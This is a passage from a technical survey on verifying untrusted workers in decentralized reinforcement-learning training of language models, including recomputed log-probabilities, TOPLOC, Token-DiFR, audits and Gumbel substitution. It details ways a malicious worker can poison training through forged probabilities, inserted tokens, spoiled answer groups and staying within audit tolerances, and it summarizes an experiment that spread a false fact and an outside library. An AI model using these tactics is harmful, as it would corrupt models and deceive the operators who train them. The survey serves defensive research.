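| Truncated ratio with the sampler's probabilities | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Li and colleagues' own method | 1.9 | 31.7% |

The untrained model scored 8.2%, so PPO with the start-of-step reference destroyed what ability the model had. Clipping didn't help, because it limited only how far the policy moved within a batch, while the distance from the sampler grew from batch to batch. Li and colleagues' own method clips the ratio against probabilities that the trainer recomputes with the sampler's old weights. It also makes one update per batch instead of PPO's four and applies a further correction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of reference. That correction uses the sampler's reported probabilities,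 so the method isn't safe with untrusted workers as it stands.

The start-of-step policy seems adequate for a lag of one or two updates at a low learning rate. At longer lags, these results favor using the generating checkpoint despite the extra overhead. Hu and colleagues trained stably at a lag of eight, but they used stored sampling probabilities and a filter on drifted answers, so their result doesn't support using the start-of-step policy instead.

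### Differences between generation and training software

Recomputing with the checkpoint that generated the tokens removes the effect of staleness, but the trainer's software still gives slightly different probabilities from the worker's. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Generation and training programs use different routines for the same calculation, and even one routine may split the work differently when the batch size changes.

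The effect can appear within a single program. Fanucci and El Hassani had vLLM generate the same rollout 128 times on one card, with the random numbers fixed, and only 67 of the results were identical. Mixture-of-experts models add another source of error, because a small rounding difference can send a token to different experts.

The average difference is small, at least for dense models. Li and colleagues measured less than 0.001 nats per token when the sampler used BF16, a standard 16-bit format, and about 0.02 nats when it used FP8, an 8-bit format. A trusted node running the generating checkpoint can therefore recover an honest 16-bit worker's sampling log-probabilities almost exactly on average. With FP8, the differences on long answers added up to 8.9 nats, which changes the product of the token ratios by a factor of about 7,300.

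Fanucci and El Hassani measured the share of probability that must move to turn the sampler's distribution into the trainer's. At positions where no token reached a probability of 0.99, the share was 1.2% for an ordinary 16-bit sampler and 3.2% for one with 8-bit weights. Computing the last layer in 32 bits in both the sampler and the trainer reduced it to 0.4%.

The difference can be much larger for individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a small average difference in every batch, but the largest differences were near 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 in probability. In one answer, the generation program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

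To find out whether such differences matter, they built a generation program, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, making four updates per batch. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. When vLLM generated the samples and the trainer recomputed their log-probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. When the ratio used the log-probabilities vLLM reported instead, the reward fell to about 0.4 but didn't reach zero.

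Recomputation failed because the trainer treated tokens sampled by vLLM as if the training software had sampled them. Suppose vLLM sampled a token with probability 0.20, and the training software assigns it 0.16 with the same weights. The ratio should be 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, but recomputation uses 0.16 for both probabilities, which makes it 1. Zhong and colleagues found that such errors shifted the loss differently for tokens with positive and negative advantages, so they didn't average out.

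Honestly reported log-probabilities correct the ratio, but the training software and vLLM still compute different values. The optimizer improves the model as the training software runs it, and the improvement may not carry over when vLLM runs the model. In a short test of this explanation, 17.3% of tokens' log-probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage after an update, compared with none when the software matched.

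Monitoring may give little warning. Zhong and colleagues tracked two common estimates of the distance between the old and new policies. Under recomputation, both stayed close to the matched run's values for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The recomputed ratio contains no information about the software difference, so statistics based on it can't show the problem directly.

They did find a combination that closely followed the matched run. It applies a capped correction weight to each token and drops answers with large total differences. Both parts compare the trainer's probabilities with the ones vLLM reports, so the best repair in their experiments still depends on the reported probabilities that recomputation was meant to replace.

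This conflict does more harm at low precision. In Li and colleagues' test with an 8-bit sampler and no staleness, PPO with the start-of-step reference reached 26.2% accuracy, no better than training without correction. A truncated ratio that used the sampler's true probabilities reached 43.2%, close to the 46.5% from the 16-bit sampler. An operator who recomputes log-probabilities therefore has good reason to require 16-bit weights, and needs some way to check that workers comply.

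For mixture-of-experts models, the trainer can reuse the experts chosen earlier, a technique called routing replay. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PR²* that this stabilizes the ratios but becomes less accurate as the model changes its preferred experts. If the worker records the choices, they are also an untrusted input, because a false list of experts changes the probability the trainer calculates. Trusted machines can avoid this problem by recording the choices themselves during a pass through the old checkpoint.

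### Tokens the worker inserted on purpose

Even if the weights and software match perfectly, recomputation gives the exact probability that the model assigns to a token. This equals the probability with which the worker chose the token only if the worker sampled it from the model.

Suppose a worker deliberately writes a particular word, so the word's true sampling probability is 1. The model assigns it a probability of 0.05, and for simplicity the model's weights haven't changed since. The ratio should be 0.05 / 1 = 0.05, but either recomputation procedure gives 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, so the word counts 20 times as much as it should.

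The recomputed log-probability is −3.00 and the true one is 0. This is the same as a report error of −3.00 nats, except that the trusted machines produced it. No cap or mask on the ratio takes effect, because the ratio is 1. The probability isn't suspicious either, since an honest worker would write this word in one of every 20 draws from the same context.

The worker can exploit this without falsifying rewards. It generates 16 answers, finds that four are right, and inserts the word into those four. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73, so each insertion raises the word's logit by 1.73 × 0.95, and the four together raise it by 6.6. The wrong answers don't contain the word, so nothing cancels this increase. The model learns to write a word that did nothing to make the answers right. If the denominator were the true probability of 1, the total increase would be only 0.33.

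In the earlier example, "thus" and "so" each have a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +1. With a cap of 2, a worker that forges its reports can move the logit of "thus" by at most +375 over 1,000 draws. If the worker instead writes "thus" every time and the trainer recomputes the log-probabilities, the logit moves by +500. Even if the worker honestly reported a probability of 1 for each "thus", the logit would move by +250 instead of zero, because importance sampling can't make up for a word the worker never writes.

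Instead of inserting the word by hand, the worker can sample from the right model repeatedly until the word appears, which takes 20 attempts on average. Every token it submits then comes from a genuine draw, but the answer still contains the word with probability 1.

Recomputation by the trainer also helps a worker that saves compute by using a smaller model. The worker no longer needs to forge anything to hide the substitution, because the trusted machines supply the probability from the model it was supposed to use.

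The table gives the weight of one token under each procedure, assuming no limit on the ratio and no software differences. The generating checkpoint assigns the token a probability of 0.20, the start-of-step policy 0.25, and the current policy 0.30.

| What the worker did | Correct weight | Using the report | Start-of-step policy | Generating checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew it at 0.20, reported 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
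| Drew it at 0.20, reported 0.10 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Drew it at 0.40 from a cheaper model, reported 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Inserted it, reported 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Recomputation gives the same weight in every row because it depends only on the tokens and the trusted model weights. It therefore fully defends against false log-probabilities for tokens that the worker sampled properly, including errors caused by bugs, such as recording log-probabilities at the wrong temperature. If the worker instead sampled at the wrong temperature, used another model, or chose the token deliberately, recomputation assigns the probability the token would have had in an honest draw. Detecting those cases requires evidence of how the worker chose the token.

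## Checking the reported numbers and the sampling itself

The random numbers used to sample a token provide the strongest evidence of how a worker chose it. Weaker checks are still useful. Comparing the reported log-probabilities with trusted values exposes crude forgery, and an activation proof shows which model processed the text.

### Comparing reported with recomputed log-probabilities

A trusted node can recompute a rollout's log-probabilities with the checkpoint that generated it and compare them with the worker's report, token by token. The operator can then reject false reports and keep using honest ones, which contain the values the generation software computed. Checking only a random sample of rollouts takes less compute.

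The two values differ even if the worker is honest, so the check needs a tolerance. The largest honest differences are near 1 nat, so a limit that passes every honest token also passes the forgery in the running example, where the worker reports a probability of 0.10 for a token drawn at 0.20, an error of 0.69 nats. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the operator has to allow some violations per answer because some honest tokens exceed it, and a dishonest worker can use those violations to forge the values for tokens it chooses.

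The limit can be much tighter when it applies to the average over an answer, because most differences from honest workers are tiny. Li and colleagues measured averages below 0.001 nats per token for a 16-bit sampler and about 0.02 nats for an 8-bit one. If a worker reports every log-probability 0.01 nats too low, a limit set for 16-bit workers catches the error, but one that also accepts 8-bit workers doesn't. Errors within the limit hardly change token-level weights, but they add up under a rule that multiplies ratios over a long answer.

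The average should use absolute or squared differences, because signed differences can cancel. This happened without an attacker in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. A signed estimate of the distance between policies was lower in a failing run than in the run whose training and inference software matched exactly.

If a trusted node recomputes every token anyway, the operator can also limit each reported log-probability to within 0.1 nats of the recomputed value. A false report then changes a token's weight by at most about 11%, while honest reports still correct for software differences on all but the most extreme tokens. This suggestion is based on the formulas, not on a training run.

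### The average ratio should be close to 1

Another test needs neither the old checkpoint nor an extra forward pass. If the worker samples from μ and reports honestly, the expected ratio in any context is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(v)}{\mu(v)}\right]=\sum_v \pi(v)=1$$

The sum is 1 for any current policy π, so neither staleness nor a difference in an honest worker's software changes the expected result. The trainer can therefore average the ratios of all the tokens a worker submits and check that the average is close to 1.

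If the reported log-probabilities are false, the expected average ratio is the sum over tokens v of π(v)·exp(−e(v)), where π(v) is the trainer's probability for v and e(v) is the reported log-probability minus the true one. Reporting every log-probability 0.01 nats too low raises the average from 1 to 1.01. If ratios from honest reports have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average over 10,000 tokens is typically off by about 0.001, so one long answer is enough to detect the error.

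Rare tokens make the test less precise. Suppose a worker's software gives a token a probability of one in a million and the trainer gives it 0.01, a ratio of 10,000. The token contributes 0.01 to the expected average, but most samples of 10,000 draws won't contain it, so their averages will be near 0.99 rather than 1. Yu and colleagues found many extreme values in a mixture-of-experts model even without forgery, and the test would need far more data there.

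The trainer also has to average the ratios over everything the worker generated. INTELLECT-2 trained only on groups with mixed scores, and because that selection depends on the tokens, the expected ratio in a selected group isn't exactly 1. For the same reason, the trainer can't require right answers and wrong answers to each average 1, even though a worker that knows its scores would make its errors differ between the two.

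Top-p sampling breaks the test because the worker never draws the tokens it discards. The sum then covers only the tokens it keeps, so the expected average is the total probability that π gives to those tokens. With a top-p setting of 0.95 and unchanged weights, the average lies between 0.95 and 1, depending on the context. If the honest average is 0.97, a worker that reports every log-probability 0.03 nats too low raises it to 1.00 and passes the test.

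Software can produce the same false reassurance by accident. If it logs each probability before discarding unlikely tokens, every logged value is slightly too low, but the average ratio is still 1 when the weights haven't changed. The trainer can apply the same top-p rule to its own probabilities, though the rule may keep different tokens once the model has changed. Sampling from the full vocabulary, as Reliquary does in training, avoids the problem.

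An average cannot rule out errors that offset each other. Suppose "thus" and "so" each have a true probability of 0.5, but a worker reports 0.33 for "thus" and 1 for "so". The ratios of true to reported probability are then 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1. Over 1,000 draws with an advantage of +1, the logit of "thus" still rises by 250. A worker can also raise the weight of a few tokens in one answer and lower the weight of unimportant tokens elsewhere. The test is therefore good at finding bugs and workers that inflate every weight, but weak against a worker that targets particular tokens.

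### TOPLOC shows which model processed the text

All of these comparisons take the submitted text as given. The next step is to check whether the worker ran the right model. Cryptographic methods can prove this exactly, but Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that one such method would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 18 days to check the proof.

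Their alternative, TOPLOC, is the activation proof that INTELLECT-2 used. It relies on the final hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers from which the model computes the next token's probabilities. The procedure has five steps:

1. Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest values from the final hidden states, along with their positions.
2. It fits a polynomial through these 128 points. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a chosen number, which makes it exact.
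3. It sends the chosen number and the 128 coefficients. This takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter model.
4. A trusted node runs the finished text through the claimed model in one forward pass and finds its own 128 largest values.
5. The node evaluates the polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own values.

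The comparison has to allow for rounding. A computer stores a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The node rejects a 16-bit proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the proof if the mantissas of values with matching exponents differ by more than 10 units on average or 8 at the median. The proof uses the largest values because rounding affects small ones much more.

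Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, with no honest proof rejected and no false one accepted. They tested three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters on A100 and RTX 4090 cards, with one or two cards per model and three attention implementations. The tests for swapped models also included a 70-billion-parameter model. Honest proofs had at most 28 exponent mismatches, while swapping the model produced at least 125 and secretly adding a short instruction to always praise tacos produced at least 67. These margins are wide, but the 100% figure is not an independent estimate because they chose the thresholds after looking at some of the same error statistics.

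The margins are much smaller for the substitutions that matter most in training. Ong and colleagues write that 8-bit and 16-bit generation are hard to separate unless the worker and the verifier have the same setup. They also expect slight changes from further training to be much harder to detect than a different model. Checkpoints a few updates apart differ only by such changes, so a valid proof is good evidence that the worker used the right model but weaker evidence that it used the right version. Before using these proofs to check version labels, an operator should test them on neighboring checkpoints from the run.

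Tolerances fitted to each model may help. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect changes as small as quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. This contradicts the INTELLECT-2 report, which calls the detection of quantized models reliable. When *DiFR* replaced the fixed thresholds with a classifier trained on TOPLOC's measurements for each model, the classifier recognized 4-bit weights from a handful of tokens, so the fixed thresholds lose some of the information in those measurements.

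*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar scheme called grail Proof. It takes the 32 largest dimensions of the hidden state at every token, compresses them to four bytes, and adapts its tolerance to the hardware. The paper claims that the scheme excludes outdated checkpoints. This is a stronger claim than Ong and colleagues make for TOPLOC, so it needs the same test on neighboring checkpoints.

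TOPLOC doesn't show that the model sampled the text, since a worker can run any text through the right model afterwards. The proof also doesn't contain the reported log-probabilities, so a worker can pass with a correct proof and false log-probabilities unless the validator compares those too.

Even with such proofs, a worker can save compute by generating text with a less demanding model and then running the right model over the finished text. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the proofs remove the incentive to do this, because the worker has to run the right model anyway, but they also report that processing finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it. If the second pass takes a quarter of the compute of honest generation and the less demanding model takes an eighth, the worker uses only 37.5% of the honest amount.

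### INTELLECT-2's checks on sampling

Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added a check on the probabilities of the chosen tokens. When a model samples its own text, most tokens have a probability near 1 and progressively fewer have lower ones. The validators looked for a second cluster near 0, which appears when a small model writes the text and the right model only processes it afterwards, because the right model would hardly ever have chosen some of those tokens.

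This can catch a substitution that TOPLOC misses if the small model is different enough. It doesn't catch the inserted word whose probability is 0.05, since honest text contains many such words. A simpler version that uses only the average log-probability is easy to defeat. Karvonen and colleagues raised or lowered the temperature of a quantized model until its average matched the honest one, and a detector based on that average then did little better than chance.

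INTELLECT-2's other sampling check was meant to catch answers cut short, since a worker can save compute by stopping early. Validators accepted an answer only if it reached the maximum length or ended with an end marker whose probability exceeded 0.1.

Later evidence suggests that this limit is far too strict for some tasks. Fanucci and El Hassani found honest answers to instruction-following prompts whose final marker had a probability as low as 6.6 × 10⁻⁷. One-in-a-million draws are routine in a batch of 41 million tokens. A limit of 0.1 also distorts training, because it removes honest answers that ended where stopping had a low probability. No limit on probability can distinguish an unlikely marker that was sampled honestly from one that was chosen deliberately.

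### Token-DiFR and shared random numbers

To tell them apart, the verifier has to know the random numbers used in the draw. Software commonly samples with the Gumbel-max method, which adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logit of each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws, each token is picked in proportion to its probability. A seed determines the random numbers, so anyone with the seed and the model can calculate which token should have been picked.

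Karvonen and colleagues use this in Token-DiFR. A trusted node runs the finished text through the model once, regenerates the random numbers, and measures how far the submitted token y fell short of the winner:

$$\text{gap}(y)=\max_v\big(\ell_v+T g_v\big)-\big(\ell_y+T g_y\big)$$

Here ℓ is the logit, g the random number and T the temperature. Suppose "thus" and "so" have equal logits, T is 1, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 1.1. Then "so" has the higher total and should be sampled, and a worker that submits "thus" has a gap of 0.8. Rounding can change which token is sampled only if the two highest totals are almost equal, so honest workers rarely submit a different token, and when they do, the gap is small.

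Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two 8-billion-parameter models and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with about a million tokens per configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The researchers capped extreme gaps, averaged the gaps over many tokens, and measured how well the average separated honest from altered setups. On the smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed. Detecting that the intermediate results for earlier tokens were stored in 8 bits took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

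The mixture-of-experts model was harder to check. When honest machines included different graphics cards, checking the average gap couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that picked one of the two most likely tokens at random 1% of the time. Detection recovered when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the worker, or when the score gave more weight to rare large gaps.

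A rare large gap is also what a deliberate insertion produces. For a token with probability p that the worker chose without regard to the random numbers, the properties of Gumbel noise at temperature 1 give

$$\Pr(\text{gap}>g)=\frac{1-p}{1-p+p\,e^{g}}$$

In honest rollouts from an unchanged checkpoint, Fanucci and El Hassani found no gap above 0.191 nats. With a cutoff of 0.2 nats, the gap for the inserted word with a probability of 0.05 is too large 94% of the time. If the worker inserts it into four answers, the chance that all four pass is about 1 in 75,000. The insertions would barely change an average over 10,000 tokens, so a check for them should look at the largest gaps.

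Staleness makes such a tight cutoff impractical unless the verifier keeps the generating checkpoint. When Fanucci and El Hassani simulated a lag of four updates and compared the text with the latest weights, the largest gap in honestly generated text rose to 3.86 nats on programming tasks. Reliquary checks against the latest weights and rejects a rollout only if a gap exceeds 8 nats, which would catch the inserted word 0.6% of the time. It depends less on this limit than other systems would, because its training method replaces mismatched tokens as training targets. For other systems, being able to use a tight cutoff is another reason to store old checkpoints.

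The same shared random numbers give a better rule for the end marker. Reliquary accepts a final marker, however improbable, if its gap is at most 1 nat. A marker that the random numbers favored therefore passes, and a worker that inserts one to stop early usually fails.

Seed checks also help an operator enforce a requirement for 16-bit weights. From single rollouts, Fanucci and El Hassani could distinguish 8-bit weights from 16-bit ones almost perfectly, but they could not detect when only the intermediate results were stored in 8 bits.

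The trainer has to assign the seeds. A worker that picks its own seeds can keep trying them until one produces the word it wants, and every token will still match. Workers also need to run a known version of the sampling code. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model proposes tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Even with assigned seeds, a worker that knows the random numbers can look for places where the word it wants was nearly sampled, and insert it only there. Fanucci and El Hassani say they can't guarantee detection of a forger who stays within the limits.

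Token-DiFR does not use the reported log-probabilities, but it makes them largely unnecessary. If a rollout passes the check under the checkpoint that generated it, the probability recomputed from that checkpoint is close to the one the worker used to sample each token. Combining seed checks with recomputation therefore leaves mainly the difference that would exist between the sampling and recomputing programs even if the worker were honest.

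### What crafted answers did to a model in training

Inserted text is the only attack discussed here with direct experimental evidence. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with GRPO on mathematics and programming. Four nodes shared their answers as text, and one of them, which supplied 25% of the data, was malicious. Each node made one update per batch with a ratio of exactly 1, so the nodes did not report any log-probabilities that could be forged.

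The malicious node submitted answers that earned full reward but contained something unwanted. In one experiment, it added an irrelevant phrase at the start of the reasoning, and after about 40 updates nearly all of the honest nodes' answers contained the phrase. A false arithmetic fact spread to about 90% of the answers to which it applied. References to an outside code library, which an attacker might control, appeared in just over half. In a fourth experiment, the malicious node submitted correct but unnecessarily long answers, and the honest models' answers more than doubled in length.

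The setup favored the attacker. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 70 times INTELLECT-2's, and the untrained models rarely earned a reward, so crafted answers stood out. Most of the attacks took longer to work on a 3-billion-parameter model. The attack failed at a very low malicious share when honest and malicious nodes answered the same prompts, but a lower share made little difference when the attacker supplied every answer to its own prompts. The experiments show that recomputation alone doesn't protect a model, but they don't show how fast a large run with a low learning rate would learn the attacker's text.

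As a defense, Blagoev and colleagues had each honest node run incoming answers through its own model and reject any answer with a token outside the 50 most likely. They chose 50 because honest nodes sampled only from the top 50. The check stopped the irrelevant phrase and the outside library, whose tokens were improbable in context. It didn't stop the false arithmetic, because a wrong digit is often among the 50 most likely tokens. It also didn't stop the long answers, because the malicious node had used the model to generate many answers and submitted the longest correct one, so every token had been sampled from the model.

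A second defense used a 14-billion-parameter model to judge each answer. It stopped the phrase and the library from spreading. The false arithmetic spread at first, but the honest models later unlearned it. The judge had no effect on the long answers.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest that public seeds and exactly reproducible computation would close the gaps, but they didn't test this. Assigned seeds would expose most wrong digits and would prevent a worker from generating many answers and keeping the longest, though the worker could still withhold whole answers. The experiments also didn't include an attacker that adapted to the defenses, so the success of the top-50 rule is probably an upper limit.

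### Random audits and penalties

INTELLECT-2's validators usually finished their random checks within a minute. Workers couldn't know which rollouts the validators would check, so cheating on any of them risked the penalty for a rejected file.

Whether this deters a worker that wants to save compute depends on a simple calculation. Measure everything in units of the pay for one rollout. Let s be the saving from cheating, a the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit detects the cheating, and L the penalty on top of the lost pay. Cheating loses money on average if

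$$a\,d\,(1+L)>s$$

Suppose cheating saves a worker 0.4 of a rollout's pay, the operator audits 10% of rollouts, and an audit detects cheating 90% of the time. If a caught worker only forfeits the pay for that rollout, cheating loses the worker 0.09 of a rollout's pay on average and still leaves a profit of 0.31. An added penalty above about 3.4 rollouts' pay removes the profit, so a modest deposit is enough. If an audit detects cheating only 5% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 79 rollouts' pay. No penalty deters a false report that stays within the check's tolerance, because audits then flag the cheater no more often than an honest worker.

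False alarms limit how harsh penalties can be. If 1% of honest rollouts fail an audit, an honest worker with 100 audited rollouts has a 63% chance of at least one failure, so expulsion after a single failure would soon remove most honest workers. In an early test of Reliquary's software, 48 of 150 audits failed because a queue had delayed them and the model had advanced by at least nine checkpoints. After the developers began auditing the newest rollouts first and dropping those more than four checkpoints old, 172 of 173 passed. A Reliquary worker that fails an audit loses the pay and goes on probation, during which the network audits all of the worker's output that is normally audited at random. This penalty seems better suited than expulsion to audits that sometimes fail honest workers.

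The calculation doesn't apply to a worker that wants to damage the model and is willing to pay for it. At the rates above, each forged rollout has a 9% chance of detection, so the worker has a 15% chance of getting 20 of them through undetected. It can also return under a new name if joining costs nothing. To guard against sabotage, the operator needs to check every rollout before training on it or limit how much any one worker can contribute.

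### Which checks catch which false reports

The table assumes that the worker knows the rules and that the trainer assigns the seeds for Token-DiFR. In the cheaper-model column, the worker generates text with a smaller model but reports the right model's log-probabilities.

| Check | One large error | Small error on every token | Cheaper model | Inserted token of plausible probability | Choosing among genuine draws |
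|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of each token with a recomputed value | above about 1 nat | no | no | no | no |
| Average absolute difference from recomputed values | rarely | if larger than honest differences | no | no | no |
| Average ratio near 1 | rarely | yes, without top-p | no | no | no |
| TOPLOC | no | no | only if the worker never runs the right model | no | no |
| INTELLECT-2's token-distribution check | no | no | if the models differ enough | no | no |
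| Top-50 rule (Blagoev and colleagues) | no | no | rarely | no | no |
| Token-DiFR | no | no | yes, over enough tokens | usually, with a tight cutoff | yes, except for withheld answers |

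## Training without the worker's probabilities

If the trainer knows the random numbers a worker used to draw a token, it can check that token. It can also work out which token its own model would have drawn with those numbers, and train on that one instead. Fanucci and El Hassani call this Gumbel substitution and use it on Reliquary, the network they run.

Other recent methods handle the same mismatch but require different things from a worker. Likelihood gating also does not need the sampling probability. Score centering requires the worker to report more probabilities than an importance ratio needs, and bit-identical computation requires workers to use the same hardware and software as the trainer.

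### How Gumbel substitution works

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each checkpoint, the coordinator draws a secret number and publishes a hash of it, so that it can't swap the secret later. It reveals the secret once the checkpoint is more than 16 versions old.
2. When a worker takes on a prompt, the secret, the prompt and the checkpoint number determine a key. A second worker with the same prompt and checkpoint gets the same key, so joining under another name brings no fresh noise.
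3. The key, the answer's number within its group and the position in the text determine one Gumbel random number for every token in the vocabulary. The calculation gives the same bits on three types of graphics card and on an ordinary processor.
4. The worker samples each token with these numbers, as in Token-DiFR, and sends only the tokens.
5. The trainer runs the text through its latest weights and finds the token that its own model would have drawn with the same numbers. It trains on that token, in the context that the worker wrote.

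In the notation of the seed checks, with ℓ now the trainer's logits and g the random numbers, the target and its loss are

$$v^*=\arg\max_v\,(\ell_v+g_v),\qquad \text{loss}=-A\,\log\pi(v^*\mid\text{the worker's text so far})$$

The loss contains no ratio, and finding v* takes almost no extra compute because the training pass already produces the logits.

Suppose a worker writes three words, with two plausible candidates for each. The worker's model differs slightly from the trainer's. Each total below is a candidate's log-probability plus noise. Adding the same noise to the logits instead would select the same word.

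| Text so far | Candidates | Noise | Worker's probabilities | Worker's totals | Trainer's probabilities | Trainer's totals | Worker writes | Trainer's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | thus / so | 0.30 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 0.40 | −0.21 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.50 | −0.39 / 0.41 | so | so |
| so | x / we | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.30 | −0.16 / −0.40 | 0.55 / 0.45 | −0.40 / 0.00 | x | we |
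| so x | is / equals | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.20 | −0.12 / −1.11 | 0.75 / 0.25 | −0.19 / −0.89 | is | is |

The two models disagree only on the second word. If the answer has an advantage of +1.73, the trainer makes "so" more likely at the start, "we" more likely after "so", and "is" more likely after "so x", since the worker's "x" remains in the context. Reliquary pays for matching tokens, so it pays the worker for two of the three.

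### What the zero-drift result guarantees

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) uses the term "drift" for an uncorrected trainer's pull toward the worker's distribution, and explains why it does more harm here than in ordinary imitation. A model that copies a fixed teacher eventually settles, but the worker's model is a slightly distorted copy of the trainer's own and receives new weights after each update. Those weights have already moved toward the distortion, so the error compounds.

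Substitution removes drift on average. Given the text so far, v* is an exact draw from π, whatever model, precision or checkpoint the worker used. For any constant part c of the advantage, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi(v^*)\big]=c\sum_v\pi(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)=0$$

In an earlier example, a worker wrote "thus" in all 1,000 draws although "so" was equally good, and a trainer that recomputed log-probabilities raised the logit of "thus" by 500. With substitution, the trainer picks "thus" only about half the time, so the expected change in its logit is zero. The model still trains on the text after the worker's word, but it doesn't learn to write the word.

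The result requires each position's noise to be independent of the text before it. This holds if the worker uses the noise in order and doesn't look ahead at later noise when choosing earlier words. The result also requires c to be independent of that position's noise. A constant meets this condition, but the whole advantage does not, because the noise affects which word the worker writes, and that word can affect whether the answer is right.

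This causes a bias wherever the two models disagree. In the example, "we" gets credit for an answer that continued with "x is", without anyone checking how "so we" would have turned out. The bias is small if both words lead to success equally often. To test this, Fanucci and El Hassani generated 8 to 16 continuations from each word at 1,000 disagreements in mathematics answers. The estimated success rates differed by 0.096 on average, compared with 0.103 at 1,000 other positions where the model was similarly unsure. Disagreements therefore don't seem to cluster at words that strongly affect whether an answer succeeds, though the test covered only mathematics.

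The guarantee also applies only before Reliquary filters the rollouts. The filter removes an answer if fewer than 90% of its tokens match, counting only positions where no token reaches a probability of 0.99. Since matching depends on the noise, filtering brings back some drift, probably toward the workers' distribution. The resulting bias can't exceed the share of answers removed times the average size of their gradients. The filters removed at most about 2.5% of rollouts during most of the production run, but nobody measured the bias directly.

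The trainer picks v* with a 32-bit last layer but computes the gradient with a 16-bit one. This mismatch pulls training slightly toward the 32-bit version of the trainer's own model, equivalent to moving about 0.5% of the probability at each position.

### What a dishonest worker can still do

A worker has no log-probability to forge under this scheme, and inserting a token doesn't make that token a training target. But the worker still writes the context, and its text determines the reward even when the coordinator does the scoring. It also has the noise for all 16 answers before it writes any of them.

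A worker could use that knowledge to choose which answers fail. Suppose the model always solves a certain problem, and the trainer's pick for the first word is "thus" in eight answers and "so" in the other eight. If the worker is honest, all 16 answers are right and the group has no effect on training. If the worker changes one digit in the result of each "so" answer, the group has eight right answers with an advantage of +1 and eight wrong ones with −1. Each of the 16 then raises the logit of "thus" by 0.5, for a total of +8, as if starting with "thus" had made the answers right.

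One changed digit barely affects the match rate of a long answer. If the wrong digit has a probability of 0.001, the formula for an inserted token's gap gives only a 25% chance that the gap exceeds Reliquary's limit of 8 nats. The gap has a 98% chance of exceeding 3 nats, which makes the coordinator score the answer again using the trainer's picks. But this second scoring happens after the update, so the model has already trained on the spoiled group when the worker loses its pay. In production, 70 groups entered training before a second scoring changed their reward. The paper does not test this attack, which follows from the loss and the published limits.

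A worker can also look ahead to a position where the noise strongly favors some word, and steer the text so that the word fits there. The trainer itself then picks that word. The worker earns nothing for the deviations along the way, but the 90% limit allows up to 100 of them in an answer with 1,000 uncertain positions. Revealing each position's noise only after the worker has committed to the preceding text would prevent this, but Fanucci and El Hassani point out that it conflicts with fully asynchronous generation. The zero-drift result also doesn't cover withheld groups.

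### Laboratory results

At a fixed checkpoint of a 9-billion-parameter model, the drift with an honest 16-bit worker was at least 170 times as large without correction as with substitution. With a worker whose weights had added noise, it was at least 4,800 times as large. Substitution kept the drift close to the smallest value the measurement could detect. In a separate measurement with an honest worker, dropping the tokens on which the models disagreed made the drift about 3.5 times as large as with no correction.

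Substitution also changes gradients that need little correction. For fresh rollouts from an honest worker, the uncorrected gradient matched the gradient based on the worker's true probabilities, while the gradient from substitution had a cosine of 0.94 with it. At a lag of eight updates, substitution came closer than the uncorrected gradient, with a cosine of 0.79 compared with 0.61. These measurements used an older sampling method that produced more disagreements.

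Fanucci and El Hassani also used substitution in the training runs on their 2-billion-parameter model. In the table, strong mismatch means a lag of four updates plus enough noise in the worker's weights to lower the match rate to 0.90. The last column shows results for a correction that masks extreme ratios and removes the drift using the worker's true probabilities. The figures are average rewards over the last 20 of 120 steps, and two figures come from two random seeds.

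| Worker | Learning rate | No correction | Substitution | Correction with true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong mismatch | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.791 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Strong mismatch | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | collapsed twice | 0.824, 0.805 | 0.844, 0.824 |
| Ordinary 8-bit worker, lag of four | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.816 | 0.765 | not reported |

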